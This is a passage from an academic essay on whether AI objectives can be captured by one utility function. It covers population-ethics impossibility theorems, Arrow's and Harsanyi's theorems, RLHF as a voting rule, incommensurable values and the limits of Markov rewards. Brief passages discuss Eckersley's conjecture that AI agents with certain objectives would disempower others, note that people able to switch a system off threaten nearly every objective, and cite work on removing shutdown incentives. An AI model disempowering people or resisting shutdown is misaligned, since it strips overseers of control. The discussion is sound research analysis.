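Dominance Addition implies only that the mixed population is "not worse" than the small one. In a complete ranking, one of the two is better or they are equally good, so "not worse" means "at least as good". The raised population is then better than the levelled one, which is at least as good as the mixed one, which is at least as good as the small one, which is at least as good as the raised one. By transitivity, the raised population is better than itself.

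The contradiction remains without completeness, which is needed only to produce the cycle. By Quality, the small population is at least as good as the raised one, which is better than the levelled one, which is at least as good as the mixed one. Transitivity then makes the mixed population worse than the small one, which Dominance Addition rules out. A designer who leaves some pairs of populations unranked therefore still has to weaken one of the conditions. In *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, Arrhenius (1999) proved a related theorem with five conditions that also allows unranked pairs. It needs no numerical scale of welfare and assumes only that some lives go better than others.

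### Leaving some comparisons undecided

Eckersley proposes building uncertainty into the objectives of high-stakes systems. One way is to use a partial ordering, which can leave two outcomes incomparable. If a condition requires one outcome to be at least as good as another and the ordering leaves them incomparable, it neither meets the condition nor reverses it. Eckersley proves that in any cycle of such requirements, the ordering must leave at least two undecided.

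A system cannot leave just one of these comparisons undecided and satisfy the principles behind all the others. The other comparisons form a chain linking the two options in the undecided one, so by transitivity the system must rank those two as well. In the example, a system that tried to leave only Quality undecided would have to rank the raised population above the small one, which violates Quality.

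Two gaps in the ordering are enough here. The system can treat the small population as incomparable with each of the other three and rank those three as the conditions require. Dominance Addition then holds as worded, because an incomparable population is not worse. Quality must be weakened from "at least as good" to "not worse", which is a fairly modest change. Eckersley points to an existing theory that may already make this change, the philosopher John Broome's view that it is vague how good a life must be for adding it to improve the world.

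The other way to build in uncertainty is to give each possible ranking a probability. For a cycle of n conditions, Eckersley shows that whatever the probabilities, at least one condition has a chance of violation of at least 1/n. He derives this bound from inequalities between the probabilities of the separate comparisons, but there is a shorter proof. Every ranking breaks at least one of the n conditions, so the average number of broken conditions is at least 1. That average is the sum of the n chances of violation, so at least one of them must be 1/n or more.

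So with four conditions, at least one is violated with probability 1/4 or more. Four simple rules show that a system can reach this bound exactly.

| Rule for ranking populations | Order of the four, best first | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Higher total welfare | raised, levelled, mixed, small | Quality |
| Higher average welfare | small, raised, levelled, mixed | Dominance Addition |
| Higher welfare of the best-off person | mixed, small, raised, levelled | Inequality Aversion |
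| All populations are equally good | all tied | Egalitarian Dominance |

A system that gives each rule a probability of 1/4 has a 1/4 chance of violating each condition. Few people would give the last rule so high a probability. If the system is instead certain of Egalitarian Dominance, its chances of violating the other three conditions must add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/3 or more. If it is certain of every condition except Quality, it must be certain that Quality is false.

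Neither theorem tells the system what to do when it meets a gap or an even split, which is a separate problem of design.

### Learning the ranking from people

Eckersley argues that an objective learned from people would have the same problem as one written by hand, because the theorems apply to any complete ranking, whatever its origin. He adds that the tension between the principles will show up in the choices of the people who supervise the system.

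Suppose supervisors compare the four populations in pairs and follow the four conditions, choosing mixed over small, levelled over mixed, raised over levelled, and small over raised. A learning system is trained on equal numbers of each answer to fit a score to every population, on the assumption that people are noisily rational. Because the choices form a cycle, the four differences in score must add up to zero, and the best fit makes each of them zero. The system therefore gives 1,010 people at 3 the same score as 1,010 people at 2, though every supervisor chose the population at 3. If the supervisors answered some questions more often than others, the fitted differences would not all be zero, and at least one would contradict the supervisors' choices. The principle the system violates would then depend on how often each question happened to be asked.

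Combining several objectives with fixed weights does not help either. If a designer adds total welfare to average welfare multiplied by 8 billion, the two count equally in a world of 8 billion people. In a world of 800 billion, the average counts for a hundredth as much as the total, so the rule is nearly the same as maximising the total. Eckersley considers more elaborate schemes, such as an imaginary parliament in which ethical theories vote, and finds that the theorems apply to all of them.

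He also suspects that certainty about values makes an agent dangerous, and offers two conjectures. The first is that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will try to disempower other agents in all or almost all cases. The second is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not do so, unless the other agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither conjecture, but supports them with an analogy to totalitarian politics, which has often rested on claims of moral certainty.

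The conjecture about uncertain agents looks doubtful as stated. A system unsure whether to make paperclips or staples needs steel either way, and its uncertainty gives it no reason to leave the steel to others. People who can switch the system off also threaten nearly every objective it might have, so the exception in the conjecture could cover the case that worries people most.

### Accepting an unwelcome principle

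Many philosophers answer the theorems by giving up one of the conditions, most often Quality. Those who give up Quality accept what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) names J. L. Mackie, R. M. Hare, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Jesper Ryberg among those who have argued for this.

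Arrhenius then shows that accepting the Repugnant Conclusion does not end the difficulty. Total welfare ranks the small population, which scores 1,000, below a population with 1,000 people in agony at −100 and 102,000 people at 1, because the second population scores 2,000. Arrhenius calls this kind of result the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Somebody who gives extra weight to suffering can accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still reject the Very Repugnant one. Arrhenius therefore replaces Quality with a condition only slightly stronger than the denial of the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and proves that it too conflicts with four other conditions that seem hard to give up. This theorem also allows gaps in the ranking.

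Some philosophers give up transitivity instead, which lets them keep all four judgments. This causes a problem when an agent has to choose among all four populations, because each is worse than, or at best as good as, another, and at least one is strictly worse. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, considers a version in which every step is a strict improvement. If an act is right only when its outcome is at least as good as every alternative, then everything the agent could do is wrong. He finds it implausible that an agent could be logically unable to avoid acting wrongly, and argues that the paradox returns anyway when we state the principles in terms of right and wrong acts. A machine with such preferences could also be exploited by the money pumps for cycles.

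Eckersley grants that one of the principles may be false. He objects on political grounds to building a system on that assumption, because experts are uncertain which principle to drop and the public has reached no agreement. But the theorem applies to people as much as to machines. A doctor, a minister or a committee that ranked all four populations would also break one of the conditions, so breaking one doesn't make an AI system worse than whoever would otherwise decide. The theorem does rule out a specification that requires all the conditions at once.

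### Denying that extreme cases count

Another reply is that intuitions about enormous populations should carry little weight in the design of a hospital's software. The conditions conflict only if populations can be large enough. If the world could never hold more than 300 people, the largest possible population at welfare level 3 would have a total welfare of 900, and the small population would rank higher even on the total view. Levelling the mixed population would never arise either, because it is worthwhile by total welfare only when that population includes at least 990 badly off people. If the number of people is fixed, Dominance Addition does not apply, and ranking by total welfare meets the other conditions wherever they still apply. Arrhenius, Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, offer what they call deflationary responses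 to the difficulties that population ethics raises for public policy.

Arrhenius defends the use of extreme cases in the introduction to his thesis, *Future Generations* (2000), where he argues that we cannot discuss moral questions without testing views against hypothetical cases. He does not try to show there that the paradox is a practical problem, which he thinks would take a great deal of work from economics, history and other fields. Most real policies have uncertain results, and *Population ethics under risk* (Arrhenius and Stefánsson, 2025) extends the problem of ranking populations to choices of that kind.

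Eckersley answers that small decisions can add up. Most people accept the principle behind each of the three steps from the small population to the raised one, so a supervisor might approve them one at a time over several years and be appalled by the result. He also expects similar theorems about freedom, knowledge and other goods, and notes that researchers have already found some about fairness. For example, if two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that predicts reoffending cannot in general be equally well calibrated for both groups and also have the same error rates in both. That conflict arises with an ordinary number of defendants, and courts use such scores. The fairness results probably matter more for Eckersley's practical advice than the population results.

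### Combining the rankings of many people

Even if each person had a consistent ranking, the designers of a system that serves many people would have to combine them. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked which procedures can turn individual rankings into a collective one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) calls his answer startling. With three or more options, no procedure meets all five of these conditions:

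- it works for any combination of individual rankings;
- if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group;
- no single person's preferences always decide the result;
- the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two;
- the group's ranking is complete and transitive.

Majority voting fails the last condition, as the company board with cyclic preferences showed. The Borda count, which gives an option one point for each rival it beats on each person's list, always produces a ranking but fails the condition about pairs. Suppose five people rank three answers from a chatbot. Three of them rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. First place earns two points and second place earns one, so B wins with 7 points against 6 for A and 2 for C, although three of the five prefer A to B. If the two B supporters moved C to last place, A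 would win by 8 points to 7, even though nobody had changed their mind about A and B.

Eckersley thinks Arrow's theorem is less of a threat to AI than the theorems about populations, because it partly assumes that we can't compare one person's preferences with another's. He also mentions people's incentives to misreport their preferences, but Arrow's conditions don't involve those. Rankings don't show how much anyone cares. If each of the three A supporters would gain 1 unit of utility from getting A instead of B, and each of the two others would lose 4, the group would lose 5 by choosing A. If the two would lose only 1 each, the group would gain 1. The rankings are the same in both cases, so any procedure of the kind Arrow studied must rank A and B the same way in both.

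The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 what we can do with more information. Suppose that each person's preferences over lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group is indifferent whenever everyone in it is. Then the group's utility function W must be a weighted sum of the individual ones, apart from a constant:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

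The proof describes each lottery by the list of expected utilities it gives to the people in the group. Everyone is indifferent between two lotteries with the same list, so W depends only on the list. If we toss a fair coin to choose between two lotteries, each number on the new list is the average of the two corresponding numbers, and the group's expected utility must also be the average of its two values. A function that preserves averages in this way is a weighted sum of the numbers on the list, plus a constant.

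With positive weights, such a sum meets Arrow's conditions except that it depends on the size of each person's gain or loss as well as the direction. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and, as with the two omelet cooks, people's choices alone cannot settle them. Lehtinen, in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, argues that it is legitimate to compare people's utilities when evaluating voting rules. The theorem also assumes that the group has complete preferences, so anyone who uses it against Arrow must assume completeness, which the money-pump arguments failed to establish.

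Arrhenius remarks that the conditions about populations depend on comparing people's welfare, which is also the usual remedy for Arrow's problem. Egalitarian Dominance, for instance, makes no sense unless one person can be better off than another. If a system's decisions affect how many people will exist, a designer who adopts the remedy therefore avoids Arrow's theorem but faces the one about populations. The remedy works for a system that serves a fixed group of users, provided that the designer can obtain their utilities.

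### What training on human feedback does with disagreement

Developers of language models mostly do not have the utilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people called annotators compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns a score r for each response from their choices, and further training makes high-scoring responses more common. The usual statistical model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, applies noisy rationality to pairs, so the chance of an annotator preferring y to y′ is

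1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

The formula treats disagreement as noise around a single set of scores. When annotators want different things, fitting it amounts to applying a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with unlimited data and if each response can be given any score, the model ranks responses by the Borda count. At the best fit, each response's predicted average chance of winning equals its observed average. The predicted chance rises with the score, so a response that wins more often against a random rival gets a higher score.

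In the five-person example, A beats its rivals 60% of the time on average, B 70% and C 20%. B's fitted score is about 0.3 higher than A's. Later training multiplies the odds of B against A by about e^(0.3k), where k sets the strength of the training. If k is 10, the odds of B rise about twentyfold, even though three of the five people prefer A to B.

Suppose C is a clumsier paraphrase of B, so everyone ranks it immediately below B. A would win without C, but adding C makes B win. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the result can depend on how developers sampled the responses. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, though developers then have to decide what counts as close.

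Other choices in training correspond to other voting rules. Many developers replace the annotators' labels with the majority's choice before fitting the model. This amounts to ranking responses by the number of majority contests they win, so A wins. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) reports that standard training can respect majorities under a practical assumption about how people label the data. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, treat the choice of loss function (the formula that penalises a reward model's errors) as a choice of voting rule, and design several loss functions with different properties.

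Real reward models have to score responses that nobody has rated, so they cannot set each response's score separately. As a result, they can violate even the condition that the group should follow a unanimous preference. Suppose a crude reward model looks only at length. All five annotators prefer a ten-sentence answer to the same answer with a pointless eleventh sentence, but four of them prefer a thirty-sentence answer to both. The large differences in length dominate the fit, so the model learns that longer is better and scores the padded answer above the concise one. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that such failures can occur with a broad class of loss functions when scores are linear in a fixed set of features, and with some richer models. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), a voting rule that researchers have adapted to linear rewards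 restores guarantees of this kind.

Training on comparisons also doesn't produce Harsanyi's sum of utilities. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites work showing that when a reward model averages over unobserved differences between annotators, the result can be very different from the sum of their expected utilities. Halpern and colleagues explain that comparisons alone cannot in general identify the response with the highest total welfare, even when there are only two responses. They also report worst-case bounds for annotators whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and whose choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula. In the worst case, the best achievable welfare exceeds the welfare from standard reward learning by a factor that grows at least in proportion to η, which measures how reliably annotators pick the response they prefer. The factor grows with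 reliability because someone who always picks their favourite reveals nothing about how much they prefer it.

No rule that uses only one comparison from each annotator can bring that factor below about η/2. Such data cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is strongly and evenly divided. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to work out how the different kinds of people are distributed, and developers could then optimise whichever measure of welfare they chose.

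A method called Nash learning from human feedback does without a collective ranking. It looks for a way of responding that no other would beat on average in the annotators' comparisons. In the example it always gives answer A, which beats both of the others. If three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next by the same majority, it gives each of them a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that the method reaches the η/2 limit. Arrow's theorem does not rule it out, because it produces probabilities for the answers rather than a ranking of them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes Arrow's theorem and its relatives as "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for training on human feedback. That seems right, because the theorems imply that every rule has a drawback, but developers can still choose which drawback to accept.

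Developers also choose whose preferences are combined. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the labels come from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the trained system follows some rule for combining the contractors' preferences, not society's. A better voting rule would still combine only the contractors' preferences.

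## The view that human values cannot be put on one scale

Arrow and Harsanyi asked how to combine different people's rankings. Some philosophers doubt that even one person has a complete ranking. People care about income, freedom, friendship, knowledge and much else. If these goods have no common measure, a machine cannot represent even one user's values with a single utility function.

### Two careers and a pay rise

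Suppose a student has thought for months about becoming an accountant or a musician, and finds neither career better than the other. An accountancy firm then offers her an extra £500 a year. She prefers this to its original offer, but she still doesn't think it better than a career in music. Philosophers call the reasoning from such cases the small-improvement argument. If A is the original accountancy job, A⁺ the better-paid one and B the career in music, it runs:

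1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A⁺ is better than A.
3. A⁺ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were exactly equal, A⁺ would be better than B.
5. So A and B are not equal, and neither is better.

No utility function fits these judgments. If neither A nor B is better, u(A) must equal u(B). But u(A⁺) is greater than u(A), so it is also greater than u(B), which contradicts the student's judgment that A⁺ is not better than B.

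The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par", and treats parity as a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) reconstructs her theory and applies it to AI. Chang thinks that the lack of a common unit, which philosophers call incommensurability, doesn't by itself make a choice hard. No common unit measures both watching television and falling in love, yet most people know which they would choose. She also thinks the options in a hard choice can be compared, because people sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one of them. They can reach that conclusion by committing to an option. If the student commits to music, she gives herself a reason to choose it that she did not have before.

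Decision theorists usually call the student's options incomparable whether or not Chang is right about parity. Her distinction matters for how a person ought to choose, but either way, no single utility function can represent the student's preferences. Unlike equality, parity is not transitive. A⁺ is on a par with B, and B is on a par with A, yet A⁺ is better than A. So we cannot sort the student's options into groups of equals and then rank the groups.

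### Ignorance and vagueness

A simpler explanation of the student's difficulty is that one career is better for her, but she can't tell which because she can't foresee how either will turn out. To test this explanation, Chang asks whether a choice would still be hard if the chooser knew everything relevant. Careers are a poor case for this test, so Chang uses desserts. Someone has tasted an apple pie and a lemon sorbet, and cares only about which tastes better to her. She finds neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but doesn't make it tastier than the sorbet. Chang argues that people have authority over their own tastes, so there is no hidden fact for this person to discover. That is plausible for desserts, but the authority has limits, because the order of questions can change what people report about their own values, as Armstrong and Mindermann noted.

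John Broome has defended another reading, on which the word "better" is vague, like "tall". An extra £500 doesn't settle the student's choice, but an extra £100,000 might. If parity had sharp boundaries, there would be an exact salary at which accountancy stopped being on a par with music and became better, which is hard to believe. Broome holds instead that for some salaries it is neither true nor false that accountancy is better. The student's judgment that A⁺ is not better than B is then not strictly true, and the small-improvement argument no longer proves that there is a fourth relation. A defender of parity can reply that the boundaries of parity are vague too.

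These readings differ in how a machine should treat the student. If she is merely ignorant, there is one correct utility function, and the machine should look for evidence about it and meanwhile maximise the average of the candidate functions. If her options are on a par, or the comparison is vague, no evidence about her present values will settle which option is better, and the machine has no special reason to maximise the average.

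### When all the utility functions agree

A family of utility functions can represent preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked. Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, quotes Robert Aumann's remark that completeness is perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. Duarte drops this axiom and replaces the single utility function with a family. One option is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the family assigns it at least as much utility. Duarte applies this to quantum measurements, but the same idea works for ordinary lotteries.

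Suppose we score each of the student's careers for income and fulfilment, so that A = (3, 1), B = (1, 3) and A⁺ = (3.1, 1.1). Each utility function weights income by w and fulfilment by 1 − w, and the student's values are consistent with any w from 0.2 to 0.8.

| Career | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (3, 1) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| A⁺ = (3.1, 1.1) | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| B = (1, 3) | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

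A⁺ scores 0.1 more than A at every weight, so it is better than A. A beats B only when w is above 0.5, and A⁺ beats B only when w is above 0.475, so different functions rank each of these pairs differently. These rankings match all the student's judgments. To settle the choice in favour of accountancy, we would have to raise both of its scores by more than 1.2. If only weights from 0.4 to 0.6 fitted her values, a rise of more than 0.4 would be enough.

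Suppose a designer ignores the gap and builds a machine that maximises the function with w = 0.8. Whenever every function in the family ranks one option above another, this function does too, so the machine never takes an option that is worse, by the student's values, than another available one. This weakens the argument against alignment, because a single ranking can be consistent with all of the student's preferences even though it cannot record everything she thinks.

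However, the machine then has preferences that the student lacks. It would still choose accountancy over music if we raised both of music's scores by one point, to (2, 4), because music would then be worth only 2.4 to it and accountancy is worth 2.6. This may be harmless in careers advice, but it matters more for the shutdown problem. Thornley hopes to use gaps in an agent's preferences to stop it from caring about when it shuts down, and a machine with a single utility function has no such gaps.

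### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think that the trouble goes deeper than missing comparisons. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach, a cluster of four assumptions:

- human behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of preferences;
- rational agents maximise expected utility;
- a system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences;
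- a system is aligned with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences.

One of their examples of a gap is a person who can stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. They also cite experiments as evidence that real people have incomplete preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' more basic objection is that people construct preferences from reasons, and a preference doesn't record the reason. Suppose a user prefers one summary to another because it is more honest, and it also happens to be shorter. A system that learns only the preference can't tell whether to make the next summary honest or short. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling human choice in three stages. People first evaluate the options under separate concepts, such as honesty and helpfulness. They then weigh these evaluations against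 each other where they can, which may leave some options unranked, and finally decide.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. This would narrow the range of goods the system has to weigh, though some conflicts would remain, because a good assistant has to be both helpful and honest. They accept that learning a reward function can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against each other.

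They also recognise that a representation of preferences has to be compact. A list of comparisons between all possible histories could include every gap, but it would be impossibly long and of little use in new situations. One alternative they mention is to give each option a range of utilities instead of a single number. This loses too much information in the careers example, where A ranges from 1.4 to 2.6, A⁺ from 1.5 to 2.7, and B from 1.4 to 2.6. If one option is better only when its whole range lies above the other's, A⁺ is no longer better than A. If only the two ends of its range have to be higher than the other's, A⁺ wrongly becomes better than B. Another alternative they mention is to keep separate scores for income and fulfilment, which avoids both mistakes.

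Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. They found the papers through citations of four well-known works on training models with human feedback, so the sample probably overrepresents researchers who work with preferences. Even so, many deployed language models depend on these methods.

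Goodman draws a stronger conclusion from Chang's theory, that AI cannot resolve hard choices at all. He argues that machine learning requires an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number, and that options on a par cannot be represented this way. But the number used in training need not measure the value of the options. Developers could train a system to predict whether a person will judge one career better than, worse than, equal to or on a par with another, and score it by its share of correct predictions. A system trained with that single score could still report that two careers are on a par.

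Goodman's main example of a hard choice is how to define fairness for a hiring algorithm. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions, and some of them conflict. That conflict doesn't show that the definitions are on a par, because one of two conflicting definitions might be better. Goodman would need something like the small-improvement argument to rule this out. He is more persuasive when he advises people to commit to a definition, which developers can then build into the system.

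### Having to act anyway

A common reply to all these arguments is that an agent must still act, and whatever it does implies some trade-off. Spizzirri turns this reply into an argument against current alignment methods.

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no fixed specification of values, such as a utility function, a learned reward or a set of written principles, is enough to keep AI systems aligned as they become more capable and autonomous. He combines three claims: that facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose, that human values are plural, and that a specification will misfit the new situations a system creates. The second claim comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that liberty, equality, mercy and other values have no common measure.

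Spizzirri accepts that a system could keep several objectives and leave some options unranked, but it still has to select one policy when it acts. He thinks it can do this in only three ways. It can use a hidden weighting, which brings back the common scale. It can choose arbitrarily, which gives up the claim that the system is aligned. Or it can ask a person every time, which is impractical. He thinks written principles have the same problem. An instruction to be helpful and harmless doesn't settle what to do when the two conflict, so the model learns an implicit weighting in training that even its designers can't see.

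Suppose a system moderates online forums and scores policies for free expression and for safety. The claim about hidden weightings is convincing if the system makes many decisions and their results add up, because trade-offs that vary from one decision to the next can produce less free expression and less safety than was possible. The same was true of the hospital administrator's spending.

The claim is less convincing for single decisions. If the system chooses A = (3, 1) over B = (1, 3) once, we learn only that a weight of at least 0.5 on free expression would fit. And some choices fit no weight. Suppose the system picks a third policy, C = (1.9, 1.9), when A and B are also available. C is worth 1.9 at every weight, but the better of A and B is always worth at least 2. Yet C is incomparable with both if the admissible weights run from 0.2 to 0.8, so the system has not contradicted any of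 the comparisons people were willing to make. (As with the shopkeeper's newspapers, though, a coin toss between the other two options would be better.)

Choosing arbitrarily between incomparable options is also not necessarily a failure of alignment. Someone who finds two desserts on a par has no complaint if a friend picks one for her. Arbitrary choice is harder to defend when different groups of people weigh the values differently, because one group may lose every time.

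The system also does not have to ask a person about every decision. It can ask only about comparisons that the admissible weights leave undecided, which are more common when those weights cover a wider range. If every mix of gains and losses on two scales were equally likely, allowing all weights from 0 to 1 would leave half of all comparisons undecided, while allowing only those from 0.4 to 0.6 would leave about one in eight. That could still be too many for a system that makes millions of decisions, though people could settle many similar cases with one ruling.

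Spizzirri objects that rules for settling conflicts between values are themselves values, and so are just as contested. But people can commit to a rule without proving that it is the only correct one, and a machine can then follow it. His remedy is a system whose values keep developing as it interacts with people. That system would also have to choose one policy whenever it acted, and so would a human moderator. Pluralism therefore gives no special reason to reject fixed specifications, and his case against them depends on his other claims. He doesn't claim to have proved that every fixed specification must fail.

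### What a single reward can express

Reinforcement learning is often said to rest on computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting this hypothesis excludes goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable goods. The usual reward is also Markov, meaning that it depends only on the agent's current state and action, and this adds further restrictions.

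A Markov reward is nearly always enough if the goal is one particular policy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives the agent 1 point for each action that fits the policy and takes away 1 point for any other action, much as Shah's construction did for histories. Difficulties begin when designers would accept several policies or want to rank the imperfect ones.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some such tasks have no suitable Markov reward. In one of their examples, the agent must take each of two actions in exactly one of two states. Suppose a robot with a mop and a vacuum cleaner moves back and forth between a kitchen and a hall. To spread the wear on the tools, its owner wants it to use a different one in each room, and doesn't mind which goes where.

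| Tool in the kitchen | Tool in the hall | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| mop | vacuum | yes | K(mop) + H(vacuum) |
| vacuum | mop | yes | K(vacuum) + H(mop) |
| mop | mop | no | K(mop) + H(mop) |
| vacuum | vacuum | no | K(vacuum) + H(vacuum) |

Here K and H are the total rewards the robot collects in the kitchen and the hall with each tool, after any discounting. Adding up the rewards of the two acceptable policies gives the same four terms as adding up those of the two unacceptable ones, so the two pairs earn the same total. For example, if each acceptable policy earns 10, the unacceptable ones earn 20 between them, so at least one earns 10 or more. Therefore, no choice of rewards can put both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones.

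Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward if one exists and reports when none does. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the policies within a set became less alike.

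When Abel and colleagues specify a task as a partial ranking, a reward passes their test if it matches every comparison in that ranking, however it ranks the remaining pairs. These failures therefore don't come from the pairs the task leaves unranked, and even a successful reward ranks those pairs.

Skalse and Abate (2024) also consider complete rankings of policies in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They want a reward to rank all the policies correctly because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. They prove that when a task has several reward functions, a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if that reward is equivalent to a fixed weighted sum of them. This result is similar to Harsanyi's theorem.

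Many reasonable objectives are not weighted sums. For example, an assistant might serve two users and choose between two kinds of task, one worth 3 to the first user and 1 to the second, the other worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second. Its designers want to maximise the lower of the two users' totals. Over two tasks, doing one of each kind gives both users 4, while repeating either kind gives one user 6 and the other 2. But if each task is rewarded separately, the mixed plan's total reward is the average of the totals for the two repetitive plans, so it can't be higher than both.

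Risk aversion causes a similar difficulty. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes a claim by David Silver and colleagues that a single reward can represent both weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse utilities. For Markov rewards, Skalse and Abate's results support the claim about weighted combinations but not the one about risk. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its total reward, and it can have 5 for certain or an even chance of 11 or nothing. If it starts with nothing, its expected utility is about 2.24 with the certain 5 and 1.66 with the gamble, so it should take the 5. If it already has 100, the figures are about 10.25 and 10.27, so it should gamble. The right choice depends on what the agent has collected so far, which a Markov reward cannot reflect unless the state records it. Skalse and Abate show more generally that if two Markov rewards rank all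 histories the same way, their totals differ only by a constant and a change of unit. Their proof covers discount factors of at least 0.5, which includes nearly all those used in practice.

### The exact conditions, and the effect of memory

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences over histories a Markov reward can represent. The preferences must meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and one more. Suppose we add the same experience t to the beginning of two histories. The extra condition is that this multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. The utility of a history h that follows t is then

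u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for t.

Keeping a promise can violate this condition. Suppose a courier robot has one parcel, which it can deliver to Ann or Bob, and the better delivery is to whichever of them it promised the parcel. Because γ(t) can't be negative, making a promise can shrink the difference in value between the two deliveries but not reverse it. If delivering to Ann was better before the promise, a promise to Bob can at most make the robot indifferent. If the deliveries were equally good, neither promise can make one better than the other.

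The robot's designers can solve this by recording the promise in the robot's state, so that the reward for each delivery depends on the record. Bowling and colleagues point out that the fifth condition is unnecessary if the reward may depend on the whole history. The reward for each step can then be the resulting increase in the history's utility. For the risk-averse agent, this is the square root of its new total minus the square root of its old one. These differences add up to the utility of the final total, apart from a constant. The cleaning robot's owner can similarly have it remember the last tool it used, and reward it for switching tools whenever it enters the other room.

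A real machine may not be able to store everything that has happened. Engineers therefore use reward machines, which store only a few facts about the past. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of an agent that must find equipment, then find gold or platinum, and then reach a market. A reward machine tracks which stage the agent has reached and rewards it at the end. Standard reward machines have a fixed number of internal states, so they can't handle tasks that require counting without limit, such as making a robot return as many trays as it took. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends them to tasks that involve counting. In each case, somebody has to decide beforehand which facts the machine should store.

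Memory of the past doesn't help with goals about what remains possible. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. An agent can obey this without ever going back, and whether it has obeyed depends on routes it may never take. The same is true of an instruction to always leave people able to press a shutdown button. Skalse and Abate proved that a suitable reward exists for any one known environment, but that no single reward works in every environment if the goal really depends on what is possible. The designers would have to give the reward function a model of the agent's surroundings as well as a memory.

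A reward cannot express preferences that violate one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, however much memory is added. Designers can easily end up with such preferences, as the assistant with two users shows. Memory lets them reward the lower of the two totals actually reached, but they may instead want to maximise the lower of the two expected totals. Tossing a coin between (6, 2) and (2, 6) gives each user an expected total of 4. By this standard the two results are equally good but the toss is better than either, which violates independence. A parent who tosses a coin to decide which child gets the last slice of cake may have the same kind of preference.

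Lexicographic preferences violate continuity, so no single reward can express them either if the agent can make the risks it faces as small as it likes. The student's inability to rank accountancy against music violates completeness, and it would remain even if her state recorded her whole life. Skalse and Abate note that specialised algorithms already exist for lexicographic objectives, for maximising one reward while keeping another above a threshold, and for some kinds of risk aversion. These algorithms keep several rewards separate or change what the agent maximises, so their designers don't have to fit the whole goal into one reward.

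## The view that the set of outcomes cannot be fixed in advance

The arguments so far have all started from a list of outcomes, such as numbers of facts discovered or populations at different levels of welfare, and asked how an agent could rank them. Some writers argue that no such list can be fixed in advance, because people cannot foresee everything that will turn out to matter and a machine's picture of the world changes as it learns. If they are right, designers cannot write a utility function over the outcomes. Keeping several rewards separate does not avoid the problem, because designers still have to decide what to reward.

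### Savage's small worlds

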